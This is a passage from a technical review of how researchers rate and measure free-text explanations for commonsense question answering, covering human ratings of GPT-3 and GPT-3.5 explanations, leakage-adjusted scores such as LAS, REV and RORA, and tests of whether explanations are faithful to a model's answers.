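| Is the new information relevant? | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Is it acceptable? | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

For a yes-or-no question, a mean of 0.1 corresponds to about 55% "yes" answers. By this conversion, raters saw nothing new in GPT-3's explanations in almost half of their judgements, compared with a fifth for ECQA's. Yet they accepted GPT-3's explanations more often than ECQA's. CoS-E's explanations added new information as often as GPT-3's, but much of what CoS-E's added was irrelevant.

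The mean truth scores do not give an error rate, because "partly true" was one of the options. A mean of 0.8 could come from 10% false and 90% true explanations, or from 20% partly true and 80% true ones.

Raters can approve of an explanation that adds little, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question is what results from applying for a job, and the gold answer is "being employed". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." Two of the three workers preferred this to the ECQA explanation, even though the ECQA explanation mentions the interview that comes in between. Someone who did not know how people get jobs would need that kind of fact.

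Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between acceptability and each of the other ratings to see what drives acceptance in general. This correlation measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Grammar had the highest correlation with acceptability, at 0.31. The correlation was 0.22 for relevance, 0.17 for truth and 0.05 for new information. The last figure means that raters were almost as likely to accept an explanation that told them nothing new as one that did.

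The 0.05 correlation calls for some caution because it pools human and GPT-3 explanations from two tasks, only one of which is CommonsenseQA. Raters also hardly agreed on what counts as new, with an alpha of 0.09 on GPT-3's explanations and 0.00 on ECQA's. Ratings this noisy cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the correlation may understate how much new information matters to readers. Still, many raters approved of explanations in which they or others found nothing new.

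#### How many raters have to agree

All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations, and at least two of the three accepted 77.9%. Both figures are for the same set of explanations, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many raters had to agree.

All three raters accepted 46.3% of the explanations that GPT-3 wrote by always choosing the most probable next word. Wiegreffe and colleagues then had it write four more for each question, choosing words partly at random, and all three raters accepted only 25.1% of these. But 79.5% of the questions had at least one explanation among the five that all three raters accepted.

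Some of this increase is due to chance. If all explanations were equally good and each rater independently accepted 60% of them, all three raters would accept a given explanation 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and at least one of five explanations would get full approval for 70% of the questions (1 − 0.784⁵). The actual raters agreed more than this, with an alpha of 0.40 on the test questions, so the 79.5% also reflects differences in quality. But it is the share of questions for which GPT-3 produced at least one fully approved explanation in five attempts, and someone still has to pick out that explanation.

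The researchers trained a smaller language model to choose among explanations, using thousands of accept-or-reject judgements. All three raters accepted 59.9% of the explanations it chose, compared with 52.0% of those to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability and 30.6% of those chosen at random. The figure was 47.3% for a version given only the explanation, without the question or the answer. The wording alone was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the gain over random choice, which suggests that raters' approval depends a good deal on how an explanation is written.

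The selected explanations were also more informative. On the 156 questions where the selecting model did not pick GPT-3's first choice, the mean rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, and the mean for relevance rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The mean for truth fell slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7. Adding a fact introduces a risk of error that hardly exists when an explanation only restates the question and its right answer. Removing vacuous explanations may therefore produce more false ones, and a study that measures only one of these faults will not show this tradeoff.

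### Explanations of a supplied answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the gold answer so that its explanations could be compared fairly with human ones. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. Supplying the gold answer ensures that the human and model explanations support the same answer, which raters can be told to treat as correct. It also lets researchers keep every question in the sample, including those the model would have got wrong.

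These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because GPT-3 had not chosen the answers, so its explanations could not describe how it chose them. The ratings also leave out cases in ordinary use where a model gives a wrong answer and generates a justification for it.

Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the same 250 questions itself, and it got 127 right. They then compared the ratings of its explanations for the questions it got right with the ratings for those it got wrong. For the 123 questions it got wrong, GPT-3 had explained an answer it would not have given.

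| Question | GPT-3 answered correctly | GPT-3 answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does it give new information? | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Is the new information relevant? | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it acceptable? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters found the two groups equally acceptable overall, although they judged the explanations for questions GPT-3 had got wrong to be less often true and less often relevant. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. That differs slightly from what the experiment shows, which is that GPT-3 can argue acceptably for an answer it would not choose. This is reason enough not to treat an acceptable explanation as a sign that the model relied on it. For example, someone reading a good argument for "full of air" could not tell whether GPT-3 would have answered "round" on its own.

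### Models that explain their own answers

In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of explanations from a model that answered the questions itself. They prompted GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, to answer CommonsenseQA questions and explain its answers. They combined 500 of these explanations with 500 from CoS-E, 500 from ECQA, and others for a second benchmark, BCOPA, in which the reader picks the more likely of two causes or effects.

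Five people from a group of 28 rated each explanation. The researchers had picked the 28 by hand after 700 people took a qualifying test, and the group went through trial rounds before the main task. Agreement was better than in the GPT-3 study, with an alpha of 0.61 for the overall rating, 0.40 for truth and 0.44 for new information. Training and the range of material probably both helped, since raters agree more easily when they have practiced and when some explanations are plainly bad.

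Brassard and colleagues scored truth as 1 for true, 0 for false and −1 if the explanation made no factual claim. They publish only the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread), but with three possible scores these two numbers determine the share of each. For GPT-3.5 the mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation 0.26, so:

share true − share with no claim = 0.96

share true + share with no claim = 0.26² + 0.96² ≈ 0.99

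This gives about 97% true, 1% with no factual claim and 1% false. The table uses the same calculation for the human collections. The other rows show the published means, with yes-or-no ratings as percentages.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | ECQA | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.05 | 1.89 |
| True | 97% | 90% | 59% |
| False | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Makes no factual claim | 1% | under 1% | 36% |
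| New information (0 to 3) | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| Has unnecessary information | 4% | 11% | 41% |
| Well written | 97% | 57% | 34% |
| Contrasts the choices | 1% | 96% | 1% |

The published figures are rounded, so the 1% rated false for GPT-3.5 could be anything from zero to about 2%. The figure also includes only the falsehoods that raters noticed. They judged from general knowledge whether statements were "generally true", so a confident mistake that most people share would pass. Brassard and colleagues also settled tied votes in favour of the better label.

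The 9% is a rough estimate of the false statements in ECQA, which the earlier audits did not count. ECQA's annotators had to refute the wrong choices, but GPT-3.5 almost never tried to. Its error rate may therefore be low partly because it made few claims.

The ratings for new information show the same pattern. They have four levels (none, some, sufficient and ample), so the mean and standard deviation give only a range for the share of explanations at each level. Between about 18% and 27% of GPT-3.5's explanations added no new information, compared with at most about 15% of ECQA's. By these ratings, GPT-3.5's explanations were at least nine times as likely to add nothing new as to be false. On average, they reached "some".

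#### Fluency and information

Raters gave GPT-3.5's explanations a slightly higher overall score than ECQA's, although ECQA's offered more information and compared the choices. GPT-3.5's were much better written, so raters may simply have been rewarding good prose. To check for this, Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 250 of the CoS-E explanations for fluency, without giving it the means to improve the content. The share that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the overall rating rose only from 1.89 to 2.06. Good prose therefore does little for an explanation with no content, but when two explanations both have some, as with GPT-3.5 and ECQA, it may still affect which one raters prefer.

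Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other ratings. New information was the most useful predictor, with 58% of the total importance, followed by truth with 20%. The GPT-3 study found a correlation of only 0.05, but it measured new information differently. It counted any new fact and asked about relevance separately, whereas raters in *ACORN* graded how much new information supported the answer, so irrelevant facts did not count. *ACORN* also used the majority verdict of five trained raters, which is less noisy than single judgements, and the same people gave the overall rating, so a good impression could raise both scores. Readers probably value relevant information when they are looking for it, but many will still accept an explanation without any if asked only for a yes or no.

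#### Which answer the explanation supports

Since GPT-3.5 was explaining its own answers, Brassard and colleagues could also ask raters which choice each explanation supported. They treat a mismatch between that choice and the model's answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. If a model answers "office" but its explanation supports "classroom", the explanation cannot be the reason for the answer. A match is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that writes its explanation after its answer can always justify the answer it gave.

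In one BCOPA question, a woman woke up, and the possible causes are that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5's explanation was that "taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of awakening", while snoring is only an indirect one. Raters agreed that this supported the sleeping pills answer, but they marked it as false and gave it one star out of five.

#### Models as raters

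Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use models as raters. To test this, Brassard and colleagues gave several models the same instructions as their five human raters. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority verdict. The correlation was 0.69 for truth and 0.71 for new information, but only 0.46 for unnecessary information.

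Adding a model to a small panel of people helped a little. The verdict of two people and a model correlated at about 0.83 with the full panel's verdict, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison favours people, because all three belonged to the full panel. Even so, Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters altogether. A model may also share the misconceptions of the model whose explanations it rates, and comparing its ratings with those of a human majority would not reveal errors that both missed.

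### Wordy explanations from newer models

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) collected explanations from six 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their commonsense questions come from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Each model answered first and then explained its answer, and the researchers kept explanations of both right and wrong answers. The models chose the right continuation 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for four paid human writers.

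Two experts rated the 120 model-written and 80 human-written explanations for 20 of the commonsense questions. GPT-4o was a third rater, although it had written some of the explanations. To limit any bias towards its own work, the researchers had it check individual features of each explanation without giving a final verdict.

The raters used a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. They first checked that the explanation stated a choice and gave a reason, then checked six qualities, including grammar, coherence and conciseness. If the explanation passed all six, they checked whether it offered evidence and whether that evidence was plausible. The two experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual features. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed this agreement measure to suit the levels of the rubric, so the figures are not comparable with kappa or alpha.

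Across all four tasks in the study, which also included spotting fallacies, reading comprehension and essay marking, the raters found few bad explanations. When a model's explanation failed, the fault was a lack of conciseness in about 97% of cases for open models and 99% for closed ones. Word choice and cohesion were rarely a problem. People's explanations failed more often for lack of coherence.

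An explanation can be wordy and still give a reason. The one in the paper's example repeats details from the question, but it also correctly identifies an appeal to emotion, and that reason would remain if the repetition were cut. Cutting the repetition from "a basketball that had a hole in it would not be full of air" would leave nothing, so that explanation is vacuous. The rubric does not separate the two cases well because it has no criterion for new information and allows evidence taken from the question itself. A short explanation that adds no outside knowledge can therefore pass. The models were instructed not to merely paraphrase the question, which may have reduced such cases.

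The result also does not show that false explanations are rare. Raters stopped as soon as an explanation failed one of the first six qualities, before they reached the question about plausible evidence. An explanation that was both wordy and false would count only as wordy. Nearly all of the recorded faults arose at this early stage, so the ratings do not measure the share of explanations that were false.

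None of these studies reports an error rate for current models' explanations of commonsense answers. Their latest ratings for CommonsenseQA are of GPT-3.5. *Rubrik's Cube* covers models from 2024, but it uses a different benchmark and does not count false statements separately. The 1% for GPT-3.5 should not be carried over to newer models, which may have more knowledge but also tend to write longer explanations, with more statements that could be wrong.

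## Tests of what an explanation adds beyond the answer

Raters often disagree about whether an explanation contains new information, so researchers have also tried to measure that information by its effect on a reader's answers. They compare how accurately a second model or a person answers with and without the explanation. If accuracy is higher with it, the explanation contained something the reader could use.

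An explanation may convey only the answer, so most methods in this area are designed to separate the effect of leaking the answer from the effect of providing background knowledge.

### CAGE

Rajani and colleagues' explain-then-predict system, CAGE, pairs GPT with BERT. It scored 64.7% on the test questions of CommonsenseQA version 1.0, about ten points above the previous best of 54.8%. The earlier system used GPT to choose the answer, so the switch to BERT may account for part of the gain. The development questions allow a fairer comparison because BERT answered them both with and without explanations, and the explanations added nearly nine points.

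On version 1.11, the gain disappeared. CAGE scored 55.7%, while BERT alone scored 56.7%. A BERT model that saw human explanations during training but not during testing scored 58.2%.

Rajani and colleagues found no obvious problems with the generated explanations for version 1.11. Many of CAGE's wrong answers came with an explanation that contained the right one. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT did not pick "dresser drawers". The explanation is false, since people also keep linens in cupboards, but it contains the gold answer. A low score on this kind of test can therefore result from how the answering model uses the explanation, rather than from the explanation itself.

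BERT relied on the explanations to some extent. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, BERT's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% it reached without explanations.

The researchers also gave CAGE's explanations to online workers without the questions. The workers picked the model's answer 42% of the time. When they read CoS-E explanations instead, they picked the human answer 52% of the time. Guessing among three choices would give 33%.

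One example shows why these percentages are hard to interpret. The question is "You can do knitting to get the feeling of what?", with the choices "relaxation", "your" and "arthritis". The predict-then-explain version of the generator only repeated the question. CAGE's output, "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", is false but points to the gold answer. The human explanation, "Your are focusing on a repetitive task", comes closest to a real reason, yet a worker who saw only that sentence and the choices might well pick "arthritis". The test favors explanations that name or hint at the answer over good reasons that make sense only alongside the question.

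### How leakage affects accuracy

When Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human explanations during both training and testing, its accuracy on the version 1.0 development questions rose from 63.8% to 89.8%. It still reached 84.5% when the explanation replaced the question, so BERT could usually find the answer without seeing the question. Using only explanations that shared no word with any choice, it scored 67.6%, though this comparison is rough because only 23% of the explanations qualify.

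Sun and colleagues examined the effect more closely, using their four-way sorting of CoS-E explanations. They trained versions of T5 to answer five-choice questions, varying how many of the training questions came with an explanation. They then gave each version the CoS-E explanations for the development questions. The table shows accuracy for each type of explanation.

| Type of explanation | Questions | No explanations in training | Explanations for 5% | Explanations for all |
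|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, does not give away the answer | 59 | 40.7% | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| Adds knowledge, gives away the answer | 82 | 46.3% | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Adds no knowledge, gives away the answer | 547 | 46.8% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0% | 54.7% | 58.0% |

Explanations that gave away the answer without adding knowledge raised accuracy far more than those that added knowledge without giving away the answer. Overall accuracy alone would make the collection seem highly informative, although 88% of its explanations add no background knowledge.

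Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations for 5% of the training questions can improve performance by 47.22%. This is the relative increase from 40.7% to 59.9% in the first row, where the absolute increase is 19 percentage points. The result is based on 59 questions, so the 59.9% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The starting accuracy is also low because the model in the third column was trained without explanations. Adding CoS-E explanations to its input lowered its accuracy on the full set from 57.0% to 46.1%. Some of the later gain therefore comes from learning to handle the longer input. The bottom row gives a rough estimate of this effect, because accuracy rose by nearly 9 points even though those explanations contain nothing useful. Subtracting that from the 19-point gain leaves about 10 points for background knowledge. This suggests that knowledge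 helps, but 59 questions are too few to establish it.

Sun and colleagues found better evidence in QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about everyday comparisons, such as whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement that is relevant without revealing the answer. The one for the feathers question is about dense and less dense substances. T5 scored 70.9% without these statements. With them, it scored 81.5% when every training question had a statement, but 67.9% when only 5% of training questions did. A model can therefore benefit from knowledge that doesn't give away the answer, although it may need many examples to learn how.

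#### Sentence order in ECQA

The order in which ECQA explanations discuss the choices also reveals the answer. They all start with the right choice, so a model can learn to pick whichever choice comes first, regardless of the explanation's content.

Sun and colleagues trained T5 with the original ECQA explanations for 5% of the training questions. It scored 93.94% when the test explanations were left in their original order, but 76.66% when the researchers shuffled the sentences within each one. With explanations for 30% of the training questions, the gap grew from 17 points to 31. The shuffled explanations contain the same facts, so the difference is due to order alone.

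Training on shuffled explanations removed the gap. With explanations for 5% of the questions, T5 scored about 86% on both the shuffled and the original versions. Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling ECQA before training a model on it. Shuffling changes only the order, though, so the explanations still name the answer.

#### Explanations that T5 wrote

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with explanations that T5 wrote after training on CoS-E or ECQA. When the answering model was trained and tested with these explanations from the same collection, its accuracy stayed below 47% in every condition. T5 had scored 57.0% without explanations.

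The answering model could use an explanation. After training on generated ECQA explanations for every question, it scored 93.4% with human explanations and 44.6% with generated ones. The generator had not seen the gold answer, so many of its explanations probably pointed to a wrong choice. The same problem may have contributed to CAGE's result on version 1.11.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

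In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that limits the influence of leakage. It uses a simulator, a person or second model that tries to predict the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An explanation can therefore score well for showing why the first model made a mistake.

A simulator can predict the answer without using the explanation's reasoning. The question alone may be enough, or the explanation may state the answer. Hase and colleagues treat these two cases separately.

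To deal with guessing, they compare the simulator's predictions with and without the explanation. For each question:

gain = correct with question and explanation − correct with question alone

The gain is the simulator's score with the explanation minus its score without it. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the gain is 1, 0 or −1. For example, one question asks when people buy more products. The answer is "economic boom", but the CoS-E explanation is "being able to use", which is another of the choices. The simulator was right without this explanation and wrong with it, so the gain is −1.

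To deal with leakage, they also ask the simulator to predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, they count the explanation as leaking. They then average the gains within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 80% of a model's explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 20% lower it by 2 points. The plain average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4 points. The adjustment stops the larger group from dominating, but it does not remove leakage, and the score is positive only because of the leaking explanations.

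Hase and colleagues used T5 as the simulator and tested explanations for CommonsenseQA version 1.0. They compared CoS-E with four ways of generating explanations, all using T5. The table gives the score in percentage points with its 95% margin, then the range over three training runs.

| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy | LAS | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (CoS-E) | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 14.7 to 16.2 |
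| An explanation for every choice, then the answer | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 7.2 to 13.4 |
| One explanation, then the answer (as in CAGE) | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 |
| The answer, then an explanation of it | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | −1.3 to 6.3 |
| An explanation written without reference to the answer | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | −7.1 to −3.5 |

The predict-then-explain model gave the simulator its highest accuracy, but its adjusted score was close to zero because about 86% of its explanations leaked the answer to the simulator. The score is also uncertain because half of it depends on the remaining 14%, which is fewer than 140 explanations. A different training run changed the score from −1.3 to 6.3.

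The best generator wrote a separate explanation for each choice, and a second T5 model then compared the choices along with their explanations. The generator's score was close to that of the human explanations in CoS-E. Hase and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two sets of explanations affect the simulator similarly, but not that they are equally good in every respect.

#### Comparison with people

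Three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 examples, drawn from CommonsenseQA and the sentence-pair task that e-SNLI covers. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer correlated with T5's at 0.53. The correlation for how much an explanation helped on individual examples was only 0.29. People were better at predicting human answers and T5 at predicting model answers, with an average difference of 12.8 points. Explanations that help a model predict answers may therefore not help people much.

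In a separate study, online workers rated explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations with a higher gain did not get better ratings. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could find the answer from the explanation alone, but the effect was small. On CommonsenseQA, explanations that passed this test averaged 2.58 and the rest averaged 2.44. The workers were told to judge support for the answer rather than literal truth, which may have favoured explanations that simply state the answer.

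The leakage check is also imperfect. On a three-choice question, a simulator that guesses at random is right a third of the time, so some explanations count as leaking by chance. A good explanation can count as leaking too, because it often makes the answer obvious.

### REV

An accuracy test records only whether the reader's answer is right, so even an excellent explanation adds nothing to the score if the reader was already right. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much an explanation changes the probability a model gives to the answer.

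They also changed the baseline for comparison from the question alone to a vacuous sentence that combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This sentence already contains the answer, so an explanation should not earn credit for merely repeating it.

The calculation uses two evaluators, both versions of T5 trained on gold answers and human explanations. One sees only the vacuous sentence and the other sees the vacuous sentence plus the explanation. Each gives a probability for the answer, and the score is the difference between their logarithms:

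REV = log P(answer | vacuous sentence and explanation) − log P(answer | vacuous sentence)

For example, suppose the answer's probability is 0.80 with the vacuous sentence and 0.96 with the explanation added. The score is log₂(0.96 ÷ 0.80) = log₂(1.2), or about 0.26 bits. A gain of one bit would mean the probability had doubled. An accuracy test would probably show no difference here, since the right answer is the most likely in both cases. A score of zero means the explanation added nothing, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely.

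Chen and colleagues averaged these scores over the test questions.

| Source of the explanations | ECQA | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People, for the gold answer | 0.794 | 0.242 |
| Model, for the gold answer | 0.781 | 0.405 |
| Model, for its own answer, with the answer first | 0.584 | 0.231 |
| Model, for its own answer, with the explanation first | 0.560 | 0.120 |

The human explanations in ECQA score much higher than those in CoS-E, as expected from the audits. But the two columns come from evaluators trained on different collections, so comparisons within a column are safer. In the CoS-E column, explanations from a model given the gold answer scored higher than the human explanations it was trained on. Chen and colleagues found that the model's explanations usually supported the answer but added little, while many of the human ones were noisy or uninformative.

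Human raters judged explanations for 230 ECQA questions as a check on the scores. They said whether each explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added. Their ratings ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as REV did, whereas leakage-adjusted simulatability reversed the last two.

#### False explanations and wrong answers

REV does not measure whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues tested it on 250 answers by replacing the human explanations with sentences from a general knowledge base that mentioned the answer but had little to do with the question. The average score fell from 1.14 to 0.26, so REV can detect many irrelevant sentences. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the 0.48 for the human explanation that a driveway is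 a place near the house for a car.

The model gave an even odder explanation when the researchers disturbed its input. Asked what is likely to happen after a day of housework, it answered "backache" and described it as being "unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line". This explanation scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for its sensible explanation of "get tired" before the disturbance.

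Explanations of wrong answers can also score well. Chen and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought from GPT-3 and from LaMDA, a Google model. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered only 59% correctly but averaged 0.99. For each model, the scores for right and wrong answers had similar distributions. REV measures support for whichever answer the model gave, so Chen and colleagues recommend using it alongside accuracy.

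### RORA

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the vacuous sentence in REV can fail to account for leakage. It tested REV on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, that require several facts to answer. REV gave the human explanations, which list the relevant facts, an average score of −0.038, but gave 0.147 to texts that only said whether the answer was true or false. The vacuous sentence had not made the answer clear enough to the evaluator, so stating it plainly still raised its probability.

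RORA, a method by Jiang and colleagues, trains the evaluator to ignore words that leak the answer. They start with a small model that predicts the answer from the explanation. A small model is poor at reasoning, so it tends to rely on obvious cues. A standard technique can trace which words influenced its prediction, and those words are the suspected leaks.

A second model then fills in new words at those places, once for each possible answer, and leaves the rest of the explanation unchanged. For example, if the explanation for the basketball question were "A hole lets air escape, so the ball would not be full of air", one version might end with "would not be round" and another with "would not be punctured".

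The evaluator trains on all these versions, each paired with the original gold answer. Its training objective adds a penalty when the same predictor does not work equally well across the different versions. It can satisfy this only by relying on what the versions share, such as the escaping air, because the altered words no longer indicate the answer. RORA then measures the average of:

log P(answer | question and explanation) − log P(answer | question)

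RORA's first probability comes from the evaluator that has learned to ignore leaks, and the second comes from a model that is given only the question. Unlike REV, RORA does not need a vacuous sentence as its baseline.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on ECQA by adding the answer to the human explanations and by replacing those explanations with texts without reasoning. They also scored CoS-E. The last column shows the gain in accuracy, not adjusted for leakage. Each method has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

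| Text | RORA | REV | LAS | Plain accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA explanation | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| ECQA explanation plus the answer | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
| Question restated with the answer | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| The answer alone | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |
| CoS-E explanation | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.235 |

The answer alone received the highest leakage-adjusted simulatability score. Its unadjusted gain was as high as that of a full explanation with the answer added. On StrategyQA, leakage-adjusted simulatability could not be calculated for texts that stated the answer, because all of them leaked it and the non-leaking group was empty.

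This problem did not affect REV on ECQA. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to CommonsenseQA having different choices for each question. REV's evaluator is not given those choices, so the text alone does not determine the answer. The weakness that RORA corrects therefore matters more for yes-or-no questions than for CommonsenseQA.

RORA is also affected by leakage. The restated question contains no new knowledge, so it should score close to zero, but it scored 0.325. The CoS-E explanations scored only slightly higher, at 0.398. This fits the earlier finding that people did not prefer CoS-E explanations to empty restatements.

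On StrategyQA, RORA's scores for model-written explanations correlated at 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. The 0.36 correlation is modest, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human ratings for CommonsenseQA. They also note that RORA does not assess whether an explanation is factual. Its scores also depend on the strength of the penalty. A very strong penalty pushes every score towards zero because the evaluator stops using even the useful parts of the explanation.

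### Passing explanations to other tasks and models

If explanations contain real knowledge, they might also help with other tasks and other models. Rajani and colleagues used the GPT generator trained on CoS-E to write explanations for SWAG, where the task is to choose what happens next in a video, and Story Cloze, where it is to choose the right ending for a story. With these explanations, BERT's accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze. The explanations were mostly grammatical and often seemed relevant, but BERT had little room to improve and may have failed to use them.

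Explanations written by one model can also be used to train another. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 explain the answers to questions from 18 datasets, including some on commonsense reasoning. They kept only the explanations that led to the right answer, then trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, either to give the answer alone or to write an explanation before it.

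Training with explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. It helped most on arithmetic, raising accuracy by more than 40 points on all four datasets, and also helped on school science questions. Zhu and colleagues found that harder tasks generally gained more. When they repeated the comparison on six datasets with three other open models, explanations still lowered accuracy on some tasks.

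When the explanations were replaced with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from what the explanations said, not from the extra text. A manual review covered 100 cases in which the model trained with explanations was wrong and the one trained on answers alone was right. The explanation was illogical in 57% of these cases, missed the point in 18%, and only repeated the problem in 23%. In the rest, the answer did not follow from the explanation.

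One commonsense question says that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because someone wakes up late, and asks who wakes up late. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. Its explanation has the form of an argument but gets the connection backwards. The model had been given only explanations that led to right answers, but it had not learned to reason reliably from them.

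LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and newer ones may gain more from each other's explanations. That gain is now hard to measure by accuracy on CommonsenseQA, because the models that Duan and colleagues tested in 2026 already answer about 90% of the questions correctly without writing any reasoning. A weaker reader has more room to improve, but the result then depends on the particular gaps in that reader's knowledge.

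### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

REV and RORA calculate their scores from the question, the answer and the explanation, without any information about how the model reached its answer. Two models that give the same answer and the same explanation therefore get the same score, even if only one of them relied on the facts in that explanation.

Chen and colleagues' results show that the score has little to do with faithfulness. On ECQA, the model's explanations scored 0.781 when the researchers supplied the gold answer and at most 0.584 when the model explained its own answer. The higher-scoring explanations could not be faithful because, as with GPT-3's explanations of supplied answers, the model had not chosen the answers itself.

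Leakage-adjusted simulatability is closer to a test of faithfulness, since the simulator has to predict the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. But the simulator predicts the same answer that the explanation was written to support, so a relevant fact can help it even if the model never used that fact. Some studies give people the harder task of predicting the model's answers to new questions. Another approach is to edit the original question and check whether the model's answer and explanation change together.

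## Tests of faithfulness that edit the question

A model that answers "full of air" to the basketball question might explain that a hole lets air escape. If researchers remove the hole from the question and the model still gives the same answer, the explanation probably does not describe how the model chose it. These tests change the input and check whether the explanation accounts for what happens to the answer.

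The results of these tests can be hard to interpret because an explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer without being false, and can mention something that had no influence. Researchers also disagree about whether the tests measure faithfulness or only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

### Noise and important words

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5 on CoS-E to write an answer and an explanation together. Such a model could learn the two tasks separately, leaving its explanations unrelated to its answers, so the paper introduces two tests for this.

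A language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's answer and explanation are linked by adding increasing amounts of random noise to these numbers. If they are linked, both should fail at about the same noise level. If one changes while the other stays intact, the model probably produces them separately.

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Without noise, T5 answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." With a noise variance of 15, it still gave this answer and a similar explanation. At a variance of 20, it produced "a hamburger is a hamburger" and fragments of the question.

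The full dataset showed the same pattern. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between noise levels of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Quality here means how much the explanations raised another T5 model's accuracy. Human explanations raised it by 21.3 points, but the model's explanations lowered it by 6.2 points even without added noise. The test therefore shows how explanations that were already poor get worse, which is weak evidence about how good ones would behave.

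The other test measures whether the same words matter to the answer and the explanation. For each word in the input, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in the numbers representing it would affect the model's scores for its answer and for its explanation. They then removed the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, retrained the model on what was left, and compared the result with removing random words. Compared with random removal, removing words that mattered to the explanation lowered the accuracy of the answers more, and removing words that mattered to the answer did more harm to the explanations.

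T5 passed both tests on both versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties tested necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A faithful explanation should depend on the same input as the answer, but an unfaithful one might too. Any sensible sentence about the basketball question would depend on the words "hole" and "basketball", regardless of how the model chose its answer. Heavy noise also makes the question unreadable, which would disrupt both the answer and the explanation even if separate processes produced them.

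### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for individual unfaithful explanations by inserting a word or short phrase into the input and checking whether the model's answer changed. If the answer changed but the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful, because it did not mention what had changed the answer.

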